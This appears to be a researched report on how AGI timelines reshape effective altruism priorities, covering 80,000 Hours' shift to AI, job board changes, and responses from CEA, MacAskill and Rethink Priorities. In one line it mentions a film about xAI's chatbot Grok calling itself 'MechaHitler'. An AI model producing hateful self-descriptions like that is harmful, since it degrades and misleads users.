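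These replies are fair. The team makes a strong case that other causes are not "useless", but a donor who can give to any cause needs to know which option is best, and the July piece does not address that.

A third commenter made a milder claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%, which could still justify moving a lot of money. Clatterbuck accepted that the chance of AI solving a problem can greatly reduce a project's expected value, but objected to applying a single discount to all projects, because AI could make some of them more valuable. For example, if AI made possible a new technology that worsened factory farming, a campaign to ban that technology would become much more valuable.

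### Putting numbers on the payoff horizon

The payoff horizon is the time between doing a piece of work and its benefits arriving. A simple formula shows how it interacts with timelines:

value = benefit × [*S* + (1 − *S*) × *r*]

Here *S* is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when the benefit is due, and *r* is the share of the benefit that survives if it has arrived. An *r* of 0.2 could mean that the benefit shrinks to a fifth of its size, or that it has a one in five chance of surviving intact. The three arguments above are all reasons to think *r* is low, and the objections to them are mostly reasons to think it is higher. Timelines affect only *S*, so someone can expect AGI very soon and still value other work highly if they think most of the benefit would survive.

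In an illustrative case, one project would produce a benefit of 100 in 2036, when *S* is 0.5, and another would produce a benefit of 70 in 2028, when *S* is 0.9. If *r* is 0.2 for both, the slower project is worth 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60, and the faster one is worth 70 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 64.4. The faster project is worth more, although its benefit is 30% smaller.

The result depends heavily on *r*:

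| Share of benefit that survives (*r*) | Value of 100 due in 2036 | Value of 70 due in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 66.5 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 68.6 |

The projects are equally good when *r* is about 0.3, and the slower one is better when *r* is higher. The slower one would also be better on longer timelines. If *S* were 0.9 for 2036 and 0.98 for 2028, with *r* still at 0.2, the slower project would be worth 92 and the faster one about 69.

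The delay between AGI and transformative AI also matters. The values of *S* in the table match the illustrative forecast (a median of 2036 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2031) if AGI transforms the world as soon as it arrives. If that takes five years instead, *S* rises to 0.75 for 2036 and to 1 for 2028, and the slower project leads again, by 80 to 70. A person's view of how quickly offices, farms and governments will change can therefore matter as much as their view of when AGI will arrive, and both forecasts are uncertain.

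Ord made a similar calculation in Forethought's essay when considering whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to write, publish and spread it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value even if *r* is zero. Ord had previously thought there wasn't enough time, and now considers that a mistake. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so losing a fifth of its value rarely changes the choice. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

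The formula covers only the claim that other work loses value. Ord treats the neglectedness of AI safety as a separate multiplier on direct work done now, and thinks this multiplier is sometimes larger than the loss from arriving too late. A comparison of AI safety with malaria work therefore has to include both figures.

### Choosing within a cause

The discount depends on when a project pays off, so it also changes how projects rank within a cause. 80,000 Hours advises people to consider favoring work that pays off sooner, whatever cause they work on.

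Bednets last about three years. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI at 5% by the end of the first year, 10% by the end of the second and 15% by the end of the third. A net that gives equal protection in each year would keep at least 90% of its expected value. A programme that improves children's education, whose benefits come through their earnings decades later, could lose far more.

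*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* makes the same distinction between fast and slow projects in global health and animal welfare, as part of its argument for spending some of the money sooner. Paying people to eat fewer animal products helps immediately but stops working when the payments stop, whereas a better welfare law helps for years. In one example, the best fast projects do five times as much good as the best slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run.

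Those ratios suggest how short timelines must be to reverse the order. Suppose transformative AI either arrives in exactly one year and ends all further benefits, or never arrives. If the fast project is worth 1, the slow one is worth 0.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The fast project is better only if the chance of arrival in a year is above about 79%. If the projects differed less, a smaller chance would be enough.

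AI can also change what is holding a cause back. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, argues that if AI will soon speed up research on cultivated meat, paying for that research now is less useful because AI would do much of it anyway. Getting regulators to allow the product becomes more useful, because regulation would then be the main barrier to selling it. The research has a low *r* and the policy work might have an *r* above 1, even though both are animal welfare work and might take equally long. Conrad thinks funders outside AI have mostly not made this kind of adjustment.

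Short timelines also make slow AI safety work less valuable. Forethought notes that outreach to high school students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated in 2027 than if that happens in 2035. The same is true of backing candidates for junior political office in the hope that they will rise to more powerful posts. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable if time is short. A long AI safety project could therefore do less good than a quick project in another cause.

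A commenter found it odd that anyone could come to expect transformative AI as soon as Conrad did without reconsidering whether to work on other causes. Conrad agreed and had been thinking about the question for months. Conrad thought few animal welfare or global health funders were likely to move to AI, partly because they knew their own fields best and an AI nonprofit veteran would probably make a better AI grantmaker. Conrad also admitted that improving grants outside AI might, on some level, still be a form of denial.

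## What did 80,000 Hours change?

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for nine years, but had also produced new research and advice on many other problems. It now largely stopped doing so, though its stated aim was still to do as much good as possible through people's careers, whatever the cause. Sixteen months later, it also stopped listing jobs for experienced people in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

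### The announcement of March 2025

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the change:

- AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.
- People still had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms settled.
- 80,000 Hours could help more people take that chance, though it would have to work faster.

80,000 Hours did not try to defend the first claim in full. It cited the Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, the views of people inside the leading AI companies, and a discussion of short timelines from the organization Convergence Analysis, whose author was about to join 80,000 Hours. This was enough to support the claim, which was only that arrival by 2030 was "plausible". The Metaculus forecast was then 2031, so forecasters there probably saw a substantial chance of arrival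 by 2030.

80,000 Hours also set four goals for 2025: to develop deeper views about the biggest risks from AI, to explain why and how people could help, to connect them with useful jobs, and to build a faster internal culture with more automation.

80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles and podcast episodes online but might promote them less. It would largely stop publishing new articles on topics with no bearing on AGI "for the foreseeable future", because it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first. When choosing projects, staff would ask how much each one helped AI go better rather than how closely it related to AI. Work on engineered pandemics could qualify, because AI may make them easier to cause. Some cases required judgement, such as an update on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's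 usual molecules.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would do less to build the EA community and "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, so those areas would become more neglected. It hoped others would fill the gaps, perhaps with a new advice service for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security, and it recommended two existing services, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It still didn't think everyone trying to do good should work on AI. It called the decision a bet, set a fairly high threshold for reversing it, and planned to identify signs that the bet was going wrong.

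At least one critic asked 80,000 Hours to keep its general service and launch the AI work under another name. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But their existing site didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was, and a second site would not have fixed that. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined to run the video programme, wrote beneath the announcement that the organization had been discussing the change for more than a year.

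### How each programme changed

The announcement did not make clear how much each part of the organization would change. A follow-up post, *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, gave tentative plans, and 80,000 Hours published a review of its progress in September 2025. Programmes that had covered many subjects changed most, while those already devoted to AI mainly grew.

The podcast had to change the most. About 40% of episodes in its main feed over the previous two years had focused on AI, and 80,000 Hours expected about 80% to do so from then on. The team was exploring an increase to three episodes a week, with the extra capacity meant for AI. Episodes on other subjects would not necessarily become less frequent, since 20% of the larger output would be about 31 a year, while 60% of the 45 interviews released in 2024 would be 27. But by May 2026, 80,000 Hours described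 the podcast's goal simply as producing AI content. By August, the podcast team had four hosts and a new name, the studio team.

New visitors to the website would still start with the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a career, but 80,000 Hours considered adding a second route for people already interested in AI. By September 2025 the web team had written a new section on AI and profiles of three more AI problems: small groups using AI to seize power, catastrophic misuse, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over what they do. The team had also reordered its list of the world's most pressing problems to match the current views of researchers on global catastrophic risks.

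80,000 Hours kept its older subjects. In September 2026, the menu above its article *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* had "AI careers" as a main heading beside the career guide, but another heading still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the "core problems". A new edition of the career guide, planned for bookshops in late May 2026, remained a general guide and added two chapters on AI.

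The video programme is 80,000 Hours' most visible new product. Its YouTube channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario. The film had nearly two million views in its first week. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, wrote in a May 2026 hiring notice that it had more than ten million. A later film about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" passed three million.

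Advising changed less, because the team already favoured people interested in AI risk. It would still speak to people who wanted to work on animal welfare, for example, but applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. By September 2025 the team had raised its bar for everyone, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%. It had also begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply.

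Headhunters at 80,000 Hours give employers lists of promising candidates. They too had focused on AI before the announcement, so the main change was speed. A search used to take a staff member two to five hours, but with a language model drawing up the list, it could take as little as five minutes. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a previous record of 47.

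At the end of the year, the team put more of its effort into searches in which a person works with the AI system, because it had concluded that a few excellent searches for top organizations were worth more than many good ones. According to De Santis, who coordinated another hiring notice in August 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in the previous quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. The database is the main constraint, since roughly half the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in it.

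80,000 Hours made only small changes to its job board at first. It slightly raised its bar for jobs unrelated to AI safety, and automated more of the selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare so that staff could spend more time looking for AI roles. For those three areas it relied more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, and it expected worse coverage in fields without a good evaluator. New and little-known charities were therefore the most likely to lose their listings.

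### What had other causes

Several of these changes began before March 2025. 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting in 2023, after a pause of more than two years. In mid-2024 it decided to set up the video programme, and it agreed the book deal for the career guide that year. The podcast started putting video first in late 2024. The change of strategy gave these projects a clearer purpose, but most would probably have gone ahead without it.

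80,000 Hours says it restarted headhunting partly because transformative AI had come to seem more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. Headhunting can fill a job within months, while an article that interests a student in a subject may take years to lead to anything. The organization was therefore acting on shorter timelines about two years before it announced a strategy based on them.

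Leadership changes also affected 80,000 Hours' strategy. After FTX collapsed, its chief executive left to run its parent charity, Effective Ventures, and the organization had interim leadership until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours said this made long-term planning harder, and that it had enough stability to develop its strategic focus only once Bowerman was in place. It became independent of Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, within weeks of the announcement, but it had been planning the separation since 2023.

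The marketing cuts came after the announcement and were not part of it. 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube channels. In the second quarter of 2025, it analysed the results and found that the advertisements were not attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so it planned to reduce marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The reduction affected several of the audience figures below.

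### Staff, costs and audience

The most complete figures stop at the end of 2024, so they describe the organization just before the decision:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million |
| Hours spent with its content | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 |
| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.0 million | 6.6 million |
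| Podcast listening and viewing hours | 275,000 | 306,000 | 375,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 279,000 | 429,000 | 563,000 |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 432,000 | 781,000 | 962,000 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |

Advising was already becoming more selective. The team held one call for about every four applications in 2022, and one for about every seven in 2024.

In February 2026 the organization reached 50 of what it calls primary staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 36.8 for 2024, which includes contractors and a share of the operations staff at Effective Ventures, and counts a part-time employee as a fraction of a person. Operations was the largest team in 2026, with 15 of the 50. Some of those people do work that Effective Ventures used to do, so not all of the growth in staff is extra work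 on AI.

Career services, which now combines advising, headhunting and the job board, had 12 people. The podcast had 7, the website 6, video 4, and marketing and the chief executive's office 3 each. 80,000 Hours planned to grow quickly. A commenter on Koehler's notice asked why one of the core EA organizations had only 50 staff after so many years. The reply was that 80,000 Hours had followed a rule of hiring slowly with a high bar, had probably followed it too strictly, and now thought its slow growth was likely a mistake. Changes of chief executive had also made hiring harder.

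By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as much time with 80,000 Hours' content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. YouTube's share of podcast engagement rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. The podcast team suspects that its YouTube audience is less engaged than its audience elsewhere, so an hour of audience time in 2025 may be worth less than one in 2022.

Website visits fell in the second half of 2025 and the newsletter grew more slowly. 80,000 Hours attributes both mainly to the marketing cuts. That is reasonable, but it narrowed its content at about the same time, so it's unclear from these figures whether the new focus drove any readers away.

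### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

80,000 Hours removed the original date from the announcement on its website and explains the change in a footnote. The copy on the EA Forum still has the old wording.

The organization gave two more dates during 2026. A strategy statement in May covers AI that can do the most economically valuable intellectual work, and the July post about the job board covers transformative AI:

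| Date | What 80,000 Hours expected |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 |
| After January 2026 | AGI plausible within the next decade, with 2030–2035 more likely than by 2030 |
| May 2026 | AI that can do the most valuable intellectual work likely by 2040, and potentially much sooner |
| July 2026 | Transformative AI quite plausible within five years, and quite likely by 2040 |

These statements are compatible, even though their dates are a decade apart, because "plausible" implies a lower probability than "likely". An event can be plausible by 2030 but likely only by 2040. 80,000 Hours also says it chose a conservative date in May so that the statement would not go out of date, and asks readers not to take it as its current view.

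80,000 Hours kept its strategy when the date changed, and its May statement is, if anything, firmer than the announcement. It now focuses on "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI, such as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It considers these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its activities if it stopped believing this.

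A few years' delay would not necessarily undermine the case, because the May statement also rests on the size of the risks and the small number of people working on them. Neither depends much on whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2033. Whether the strategy depends too much on such forecasts is a separate dispute.

In its May statement, 80,000 Hours also moves a little further from the EA movement. It considers itself part of the EA ecosystem, but aims to act on its own views and appeal to a much wider audience, mainly English speakers aged 18 to 45 who are unusually able and open to its way of thinking. Its target audience also includes the language models that serve this group, presumably because many people in the group now get career advice from chatbots.

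### The job board in July 2026

The next large change was to the job board, which had stayed broader than the other programmes. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, the board's manager announced that it would no longer list mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare or climate change.

New models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos, had improved faster than expected. The manager now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years, and very unlikely that progress would level off first. With so little time, the transition also seemed unlikely to go well by default. The manager concluded that work on transformative AI had become much more valuable relative to work in the three other areas, and described the situation as "all-hands-on-deck". In the manager's view, making sure the transition goes well is now the most important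 thing even for someone who cares most about human health or animals.

Several kinds of job remain on the board:

- Entry-level and junior roles in the three areas stay, because people can build career capital in them, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that make them more useful later. Many EA charities in global health, for instance, teach people to estimate probabilities carefully.
- Biosecurity and nuclear security roles stay at every level, since AI could help people build weapons or upset the balance between nuclear powers. The manager also thinks biosecurity would be worth doing without AI.
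- Roles in building the EA community and in macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about humanity's future, stay because people need to keep asking which cause matters most.

80,000 Hours therefore still lists a junior job at a malaria charity, but mainly in the hope that whoever takes it will later work on AI. The manager acknowledges that the charity values the job for a different reason and has promised to make this clearer on the job board. Listing the job also implies that a few years of preparation can still be useful. Someone certain that transformative AI would arrive by 2028 would have little reason to recommend it.

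It is hard to tell how many roles the change removes. Barnes, who runs the job board, found that 133 of the 287 biosecurity roles it listed in 2025 (46%) required at least five years of experience. If global health jobs have a similar mix, the new rule would exclude almost half of them. That may overstate the loss, since 80,000 Hours reports no dramatic drop in the number of roles in the three areas and planned to accept slightly more junior ones.

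The manager also answered several objections, including that work outside AI is much more tractable. 80,000 Hours accepts this but thinks the greater urgency and importance of AI outweigh it. The post gives no figures for either side, so readers who put more weight on proven results have little reason to change their minds.

Another objection is that some people can do the most good outside AI because of their particular skills. The manager replies that suitability usually depends on the type of role, as every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This reply works well for an operations manager but less well for a specialist in malaria drugs or farm animal welfare law, and people with ten years of specialized experience are the ones who lose their listings. The manager argues more convincingly that any job board with a minimum standard will exclude some people's best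 option, but that having one lets users know what 80,000 Hours really thinks.

The manager cites click data to address the risk of losing users. Since the change of strategy in 2025, roughly 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of both. A large fall in use therefore seems unlikely.

The figures are much weaker evidence of what people would have wanted from a broader job board. By then 80,000 Hours had spent over a year giving AI roles more prominence, listing other roles more selectively and attracting new users with films about AI. People who wanted jobs in global health may have stopped visiting or never started. Users can also click only on listed jobs, so the percentages partly reflect the mix of listings. The 88% may also include people who clicked mainly on jobs preventing pandemics,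 because the post treats biosecurity as a risk that AI makes worse.

The manager would have gone ahead even if the data had pointed to a loss of users, because 80,000 Hours no longer believed these roles were good enough to recommend. The manager admitted that this judgment could be wrong, and that on some reasonable views other work could do as much good. The board now links more prominently to the EA Opportunity Board, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives. 80,000 Hours coordinated with all three beforehand so that the organizations it had listed for years would still have somewhere to advertise.

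Later in the year, 80,000 Hours also began to address people who can't change careers. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), a newsletter of 25 November, proposed seven projects for members of the public who can't work on AI full time. Wiblin writes that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few treat it as an extremely important issue. If more did, Wiblin argues, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster. The success of this work would be even harder to measure than that of career advice.

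### What the figures show about impact

80,000 Hours tries to change what people do with their careers, so views and clicks matter only if they eventually lead someone to more useful work. The closest measure it publishes is placements, which count the people who found a job or another opportunity through one of its services.

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and 40 so far in 2025. The lower count for 2025 doesn't mean the board had become less effective, because 80,000 Hours often learns of placements long after they happen. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. The count also depends on how actively 80,000 Hours looks for placements. When it later surveyed 91 organizations, it learned of about 181 more.

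At the 45 surveyed organizations that gave usable answers about candidate quality, people who applied through the job board made up 20.8% of the top candidates. That is a large share for one website, though organizations that rely on the board may have been more willing to answer. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, but they were receiving more weak applications through the board than in 2024, so a rise in clicks can also mean more work for the people who read the applications.

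The headhunting figures come closer to measuring what difference the service made, because the team asks whether the employer would have found the person anyway. Between 2023 and September 2025, the team ran 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. More than half of the searches were from 2025, so some would not have had time to lead to a hire. De Santis later reported that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

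Cost per hour of audience time is a much less useful measure. A commenter on the Forum version of the review calculated that 80,000 Hours spent $14.90 for each hour people spent with its content in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. But the costs include advising and the job board, while time spent on either isn't counted in the hours. Video also distorts the comparison. Engagement more than doubled in 2025, so the cost per hour must have fallen unless total costs also more than doubled, even if no viewer went on to do anything about AI.

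Even a perfect count of placements would not show whether the new strategy was right, because that depends on what each person would have done otherwise, how much good they do in the new job, and how many people would have found useful work in other fields if 80,000 Hours had kept its general service. None of these figures include the people in that last group. Older surveys don't help much either. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA, more than named anything else, but that was a result of the broader service.

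The evidence also comes almost entirely from 80,000 Hours. The organisation acknowledged that its 2025 review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it wanted to be brief and problems take longer to explain. It has since replaced its in-depth reviews with short updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews*. In early September 2026, the latest update was still the one for the second half of 2025, which reports hiring, output and placements but doesn't mention the signs that were supposed to show whether the bet was going wrong.

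## What did other organizations do?

Not every EA organization followed 80,000 Hours' decision. CEA kept its general mission, and Rethink Priorities added AI teams but still researches global health and animals. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wanted EA to work on many more AGI-related problems than AI safety usually covers.

### CEA keeps its general mission

CEA's board was open to other directions while it was looking for a new chief executive, but Zach, who got the job, kept the principles-first approach. In CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Zach and Oscar, the chief of staff, list "becoming an AI org" among the options they turned down.

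Zach had defended this choice in August 2024, arguing that priorities will change again and that a community devoted purely to making AI safe might be worse at dealing with other problems, such as how to govern a world that already has AGI or whether digital minds can feel anything. Zach also thinks the general question of how to do good attracts people whom a single cause would never reach. A friend spent years trying to interest Zach in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Zach saw the field as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. Zach came to take it seriously only after joining Open Philanthropy and spending many hours with people who had the same values but different priorities. This is one person's experience, and it supports a general mission partly because it ends in AI safety, so it may be less reassuring to someone who doubts that AI should come first.

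CEA's principles-first approach has never required it to give every cause equal time. Its introductory course spends three weeks on ideas illustrated with global health and animal welfare, then three on longtermism, risks from AI, and the claim that this may be the most important century. In an informal 2023 survey, CEA's staff chose existential risk as a priority more often than anything else. Because most of CEA's money was meant for catastrophic risks, Zach thought it would probably be wrong to spend it on a conference purely about animals. CEA also doesn't try to match the priorities of EA's members, because Zach regards the community as CEA's team rather than its customers.

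EA Global conferences still covered many causes in 2025. The London conference drew 1,596 people, more than any earlier conference in the series. According to the organizers, its programme included a panel on insect farming and early results from a model of digital consciousness. On the page for the New York conference, the organizers promised "the full range of causes". But these descriptions don't give each cause's share of the sessions, so it's unclear whether existential risk took up more or less of the main-stage content than in 2023, when its share was about 43%.

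When 80,000 Hours announced its change, the chief of staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied that CEA's approach would stay the same. The chief of staff called reducing AI risk critically important, acknowledged that the two organizations might disagree about some details, and expected CEA to fill some of the gaps.

CEA then grew faster than it had planned. Zach and Oscar (2026) report that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of engagement it tracks, against a target of 7.5–10%. Numbers had fallen moderately over the previous two years. Spending on the same activities rose by only 0.4%, to $20.5 million, although the staff grew from 42 to 66. Operations accounts for 11 of the 24 added staff, since CEA has been taking over work that Effective Ventures used to do for it.

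So a general EA organization could still attract people in the year that 80,000 Hours concentrated on AI. But the figures don't separate people by cause, so someone who discovered EA through CEA and went straight into AI safety counts the same as someone who went to work on malaria. CEA had also deliberately put growth aside in 2024, which may have made some of the following year's gains easier.

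CEA chose a lower growth target of 10–15% for 2026 because it wants to spend much of the year preparing for far faster growth from 2027. That plan makes little sense for anyone confident that AGI will arrive in 2027.

CEA also took over EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, in July 2025. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other funds, including the one for the long-term future, stayed in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for people to lead them. Animal welfare was the cause that grew, and the most obvious reason is that its fund had a full-time chair.

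### Career advice outside AI

Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, the two services that 80,000 Hours had recommended, have both grown since 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy, but that change is probably not the main reason.

Probably Good advises people across many causes. It began to expand after Coefficient Giving made it a large grant in late 2024, several months before the announcement. About a year and a half later, Probably Good reported that it had since helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. The earlier figure must have been about five, so the growth rate is less striking than it sounds. As a commenter pointed out, it is also hard to tell how many would have made the move anyway.

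Probably Good relaunched its individual advising in 2025 and by November had roughly doubled the number of people it could advise, according to its *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025). It may also receive more money, since the April *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) includes plans to nearly triple the money available through a fund for effective giving and careers whose grantees include Probably Good.

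Animal Advocacy Careers helped 26 people into new roles in 2024 and held more than 100 coaching sessions. It aimed for 240 sessions in 2025, less than a fifth of the 1,317 advising calls 80,000 Hours held in 2024, though it serves only one cause. By autumn 2026 it was hiring a chief operating officer for "a period of significant growth". It said it had helped more than 400 people over the last few years to find roles they probably wouldn't have got otherwise, though its EA Forum profile still gave a "cautious estimate" of 93. The figure of 400 is hard to reconcile with 26 in 2024 unless the service has grown extremely fast or now counts more kinds of role.

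### MacAskill's longer list

In October 2025, MacAskill set out a different plan in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). The essay began as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of senior people at EA organizations.

MacAskill noticed two common reactions to the rise of AI safety. Some people, many of them deeply involved in AI safety, thought of EA as a legacy movement. In their view, it had helped them see the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else, but they had now found the problem of their time and could just work on it. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill rejects both views and thinks EA should make the transition to a world with AGI a major part of its identity, while continuing its existing work.

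By MacAskill's count, EA's current causes are mainly global health, factory farming, AI safety, biosecurity and "meta" work such as community building. The essay adds eleven more:

- AI character, meaning how an AI system should behave, and whether it should simply follow instructions or have values of its own
- The welfare of AI systems and other digital minds
- Economic and political rights for AI systems
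- Persuasion by AI, and its effects on people's ability to find out what is true
- AI tools that help people reason, make decisions and coordinate
- The risk that a small group uses AI to stage a coup
- Preserving democracy
- Gradual disempowerment
- The governance of space
- S-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- Macrostrategy

MacAskill does not rank the causes outside EA's traditional ones or think they should all get equal weight. As a rough guide, he suggests that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on these causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He also suggests that these causes should make up at least 30% of EA's teaching material, and that the AGI transition should take up about half of EA's public debate online.

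The main argument is that these fields are important and have far fewer people than AI safety. Anyone who wants to work on technical AI safety can apply to training fellowships, and some employers offer new researchers around $1 million a year including equity. Someone who wants to work on AI rights has almost nothing comparable. MacAskill admits that the shortage of organizations to join is also the proposal's biggest weakness. Most people interested in these fields would have to do something else for a few years before moving into them, much as people interested in AI takeover or biosecurity had to in about 2014.

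MacAskill also argues from timelines that work on AI rights or the governance of space suits students better than AI safety, an argument few people in AI safety make. A typical member of a university EA group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028, with only a few years left on MacAskill's median timeline and almost none on shorter ones. Work on AI rights or space governance would still matter after that. The best counterargument MacAskill had heard was that AI safety is booming, and a university without an AI safety group would miss the boom. MacAskill's best guess is that universities should have both an EA group and an AI safety group, with shared events.

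The essay makes requests of several organizations:

- AI safety groups should cover more of the new fields.
- The EA Forum should become a place where people who work on AI want to write, and EA's courses should cover preparation for AGI.
- Conference organizers should persuade experienced people to attend, and hold some events that are less like job fairs.
- 80,000 Hours should publish more about these careers, although it had "already moved significantly in this direction".

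Some of this conflicts with CEA's strategy. MacAskill supports being principles-first, but worries that people use the phrase as an excuse to keep the same causes. An organization can be neutral about causes and still concentrate on one. The start-up investor Y Combinator is similarly open to companies in any industry, yet MacAskill estimates that about 90% of its recent companies work on AI.

MacAskill also thinks improving EA's culture has become more urgent than adding members, because recruitment takes years to have an effect, while existing members can change what they work on fairly quickly. EA's resources are also likely to grow without more recruitment, because hundreds of people with shares in AI companies will have large sums to give away. CEA did not take this advice, at least on growth.

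MacAskill asked what CEA had achieved in two years of work on its other main project, improving EA's public image. Zach and Oscar later conceded that their work on the brand outside the community had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes", though they thought morale within the community had improved.

### Replies to MacAskill

A commenter named Nick objected that new ideas are a poor measure of EA's health, because most good comes from people carrying out old ones. For instance, GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. MacAskill agreed that these were real successes, but said the aim of EA is to do the *most* good. If the next two decades bring more change than the last two centuries, as he expects, the old list of causes is unlikely to stay right.

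Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, raised a more fundamental problem. Some of the new fields depend on questions that philosophers have failed to answer for centuries, such as what consciousness is. People may not be able to answer them in time without pausing AI development for decades. If EA builds a movement around these problems, its members may become overconfident in their own answers, and their jobs and status will depend on having answers. That could make it harder to persuade anyone that a pause is necessary.

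MacAskill replied that short delays are the most valuable ones. If the value of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of the time available, going from six months to a year adds as much as going from ten years to twenty, because both double the time. The extra six months is also much easier to get. There is plenty to do even without a slowdown, such as making sure that people use AI to work on these questions as soon as it is capable of helping.

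Wei Dai's answer was that several problems may all need solving, which changes the shape of the curve. In one example, the chance of solving a single problem after *x* years is

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

This gives a 50% chance of solving the problem at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so each decade adds half as much as the one before. But if a good future requires solving four such problems, and they are independent, the chance of solving all four is *f*(*x*)^4, or about 6%, 32% and 59%. The second decade then adds 27 percentage points, slightly more than the first, and a short pause would miss much of the benefit.

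The example shows that long pauses can be worth more than MacAskill's formula implies, though the result depends on how many problems are essential and how hard they are, which neither MacAskill nor Wei Dai has a good way to estimate. Wei Dai's worry about overconfidence doesn't depend on the curve, and MacAskill's replies do less to answer it.

Another commenter, who already worked on several of these topics, was wary of the recruits EA would send. Many people in EA are consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and they tend to think in terms of individuals. That may be the wrong way to study how AI changes a culture or moves power from people to institutions. The commenter would not have chosen to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist.

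### Rethink Priorities adds AI to its portfolio

Rethink Priorities was already studying digital minds before MacAskill's essay. Its chief executive, Davis (2025), reports that in 2025 it developed a model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious under many theories of consciousness, and estimated how many digital minds there might be by 2050. It planned two larger AI programmes for 2026.

The AI Cognition Initiative would continue this research and also study how AI systems handle risk. Researchers would measure how willing the systems are to gamble, test whether they take more risks when dealing with a risk-seeking AI agent, and look for ways to adjust their risk-taking. A new AI Strategy team would identify gaps in AI safety and governance, advise funders and governments, and perhaps help start organizations to fill those gaps.

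Rethink Priorities set its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million if it didn't grow, and thought it could make good use of at least $9.3 million. Davis divides the money as follows:

| Area | Estimated spending in 2025 | Room for more funding through 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | $1,785,000 |
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | $2,185,000 |
| Worldview investigations, including digital minds | $825,000 | $2,000,000 |
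| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | $305,000 |
| AI strategy | $25,000 | $525,000 |
| Core operations | $1,915,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Total | $5,750,000 | $9,300,000 |

AI strategy gets less than 6% of the larger total. The team could employ two researchers for a year with $270,000, or four with $525,000. Animal welfare is the largest research area in both columns. Worldview investigations would use $825,000 of its $2 million to compare causes.

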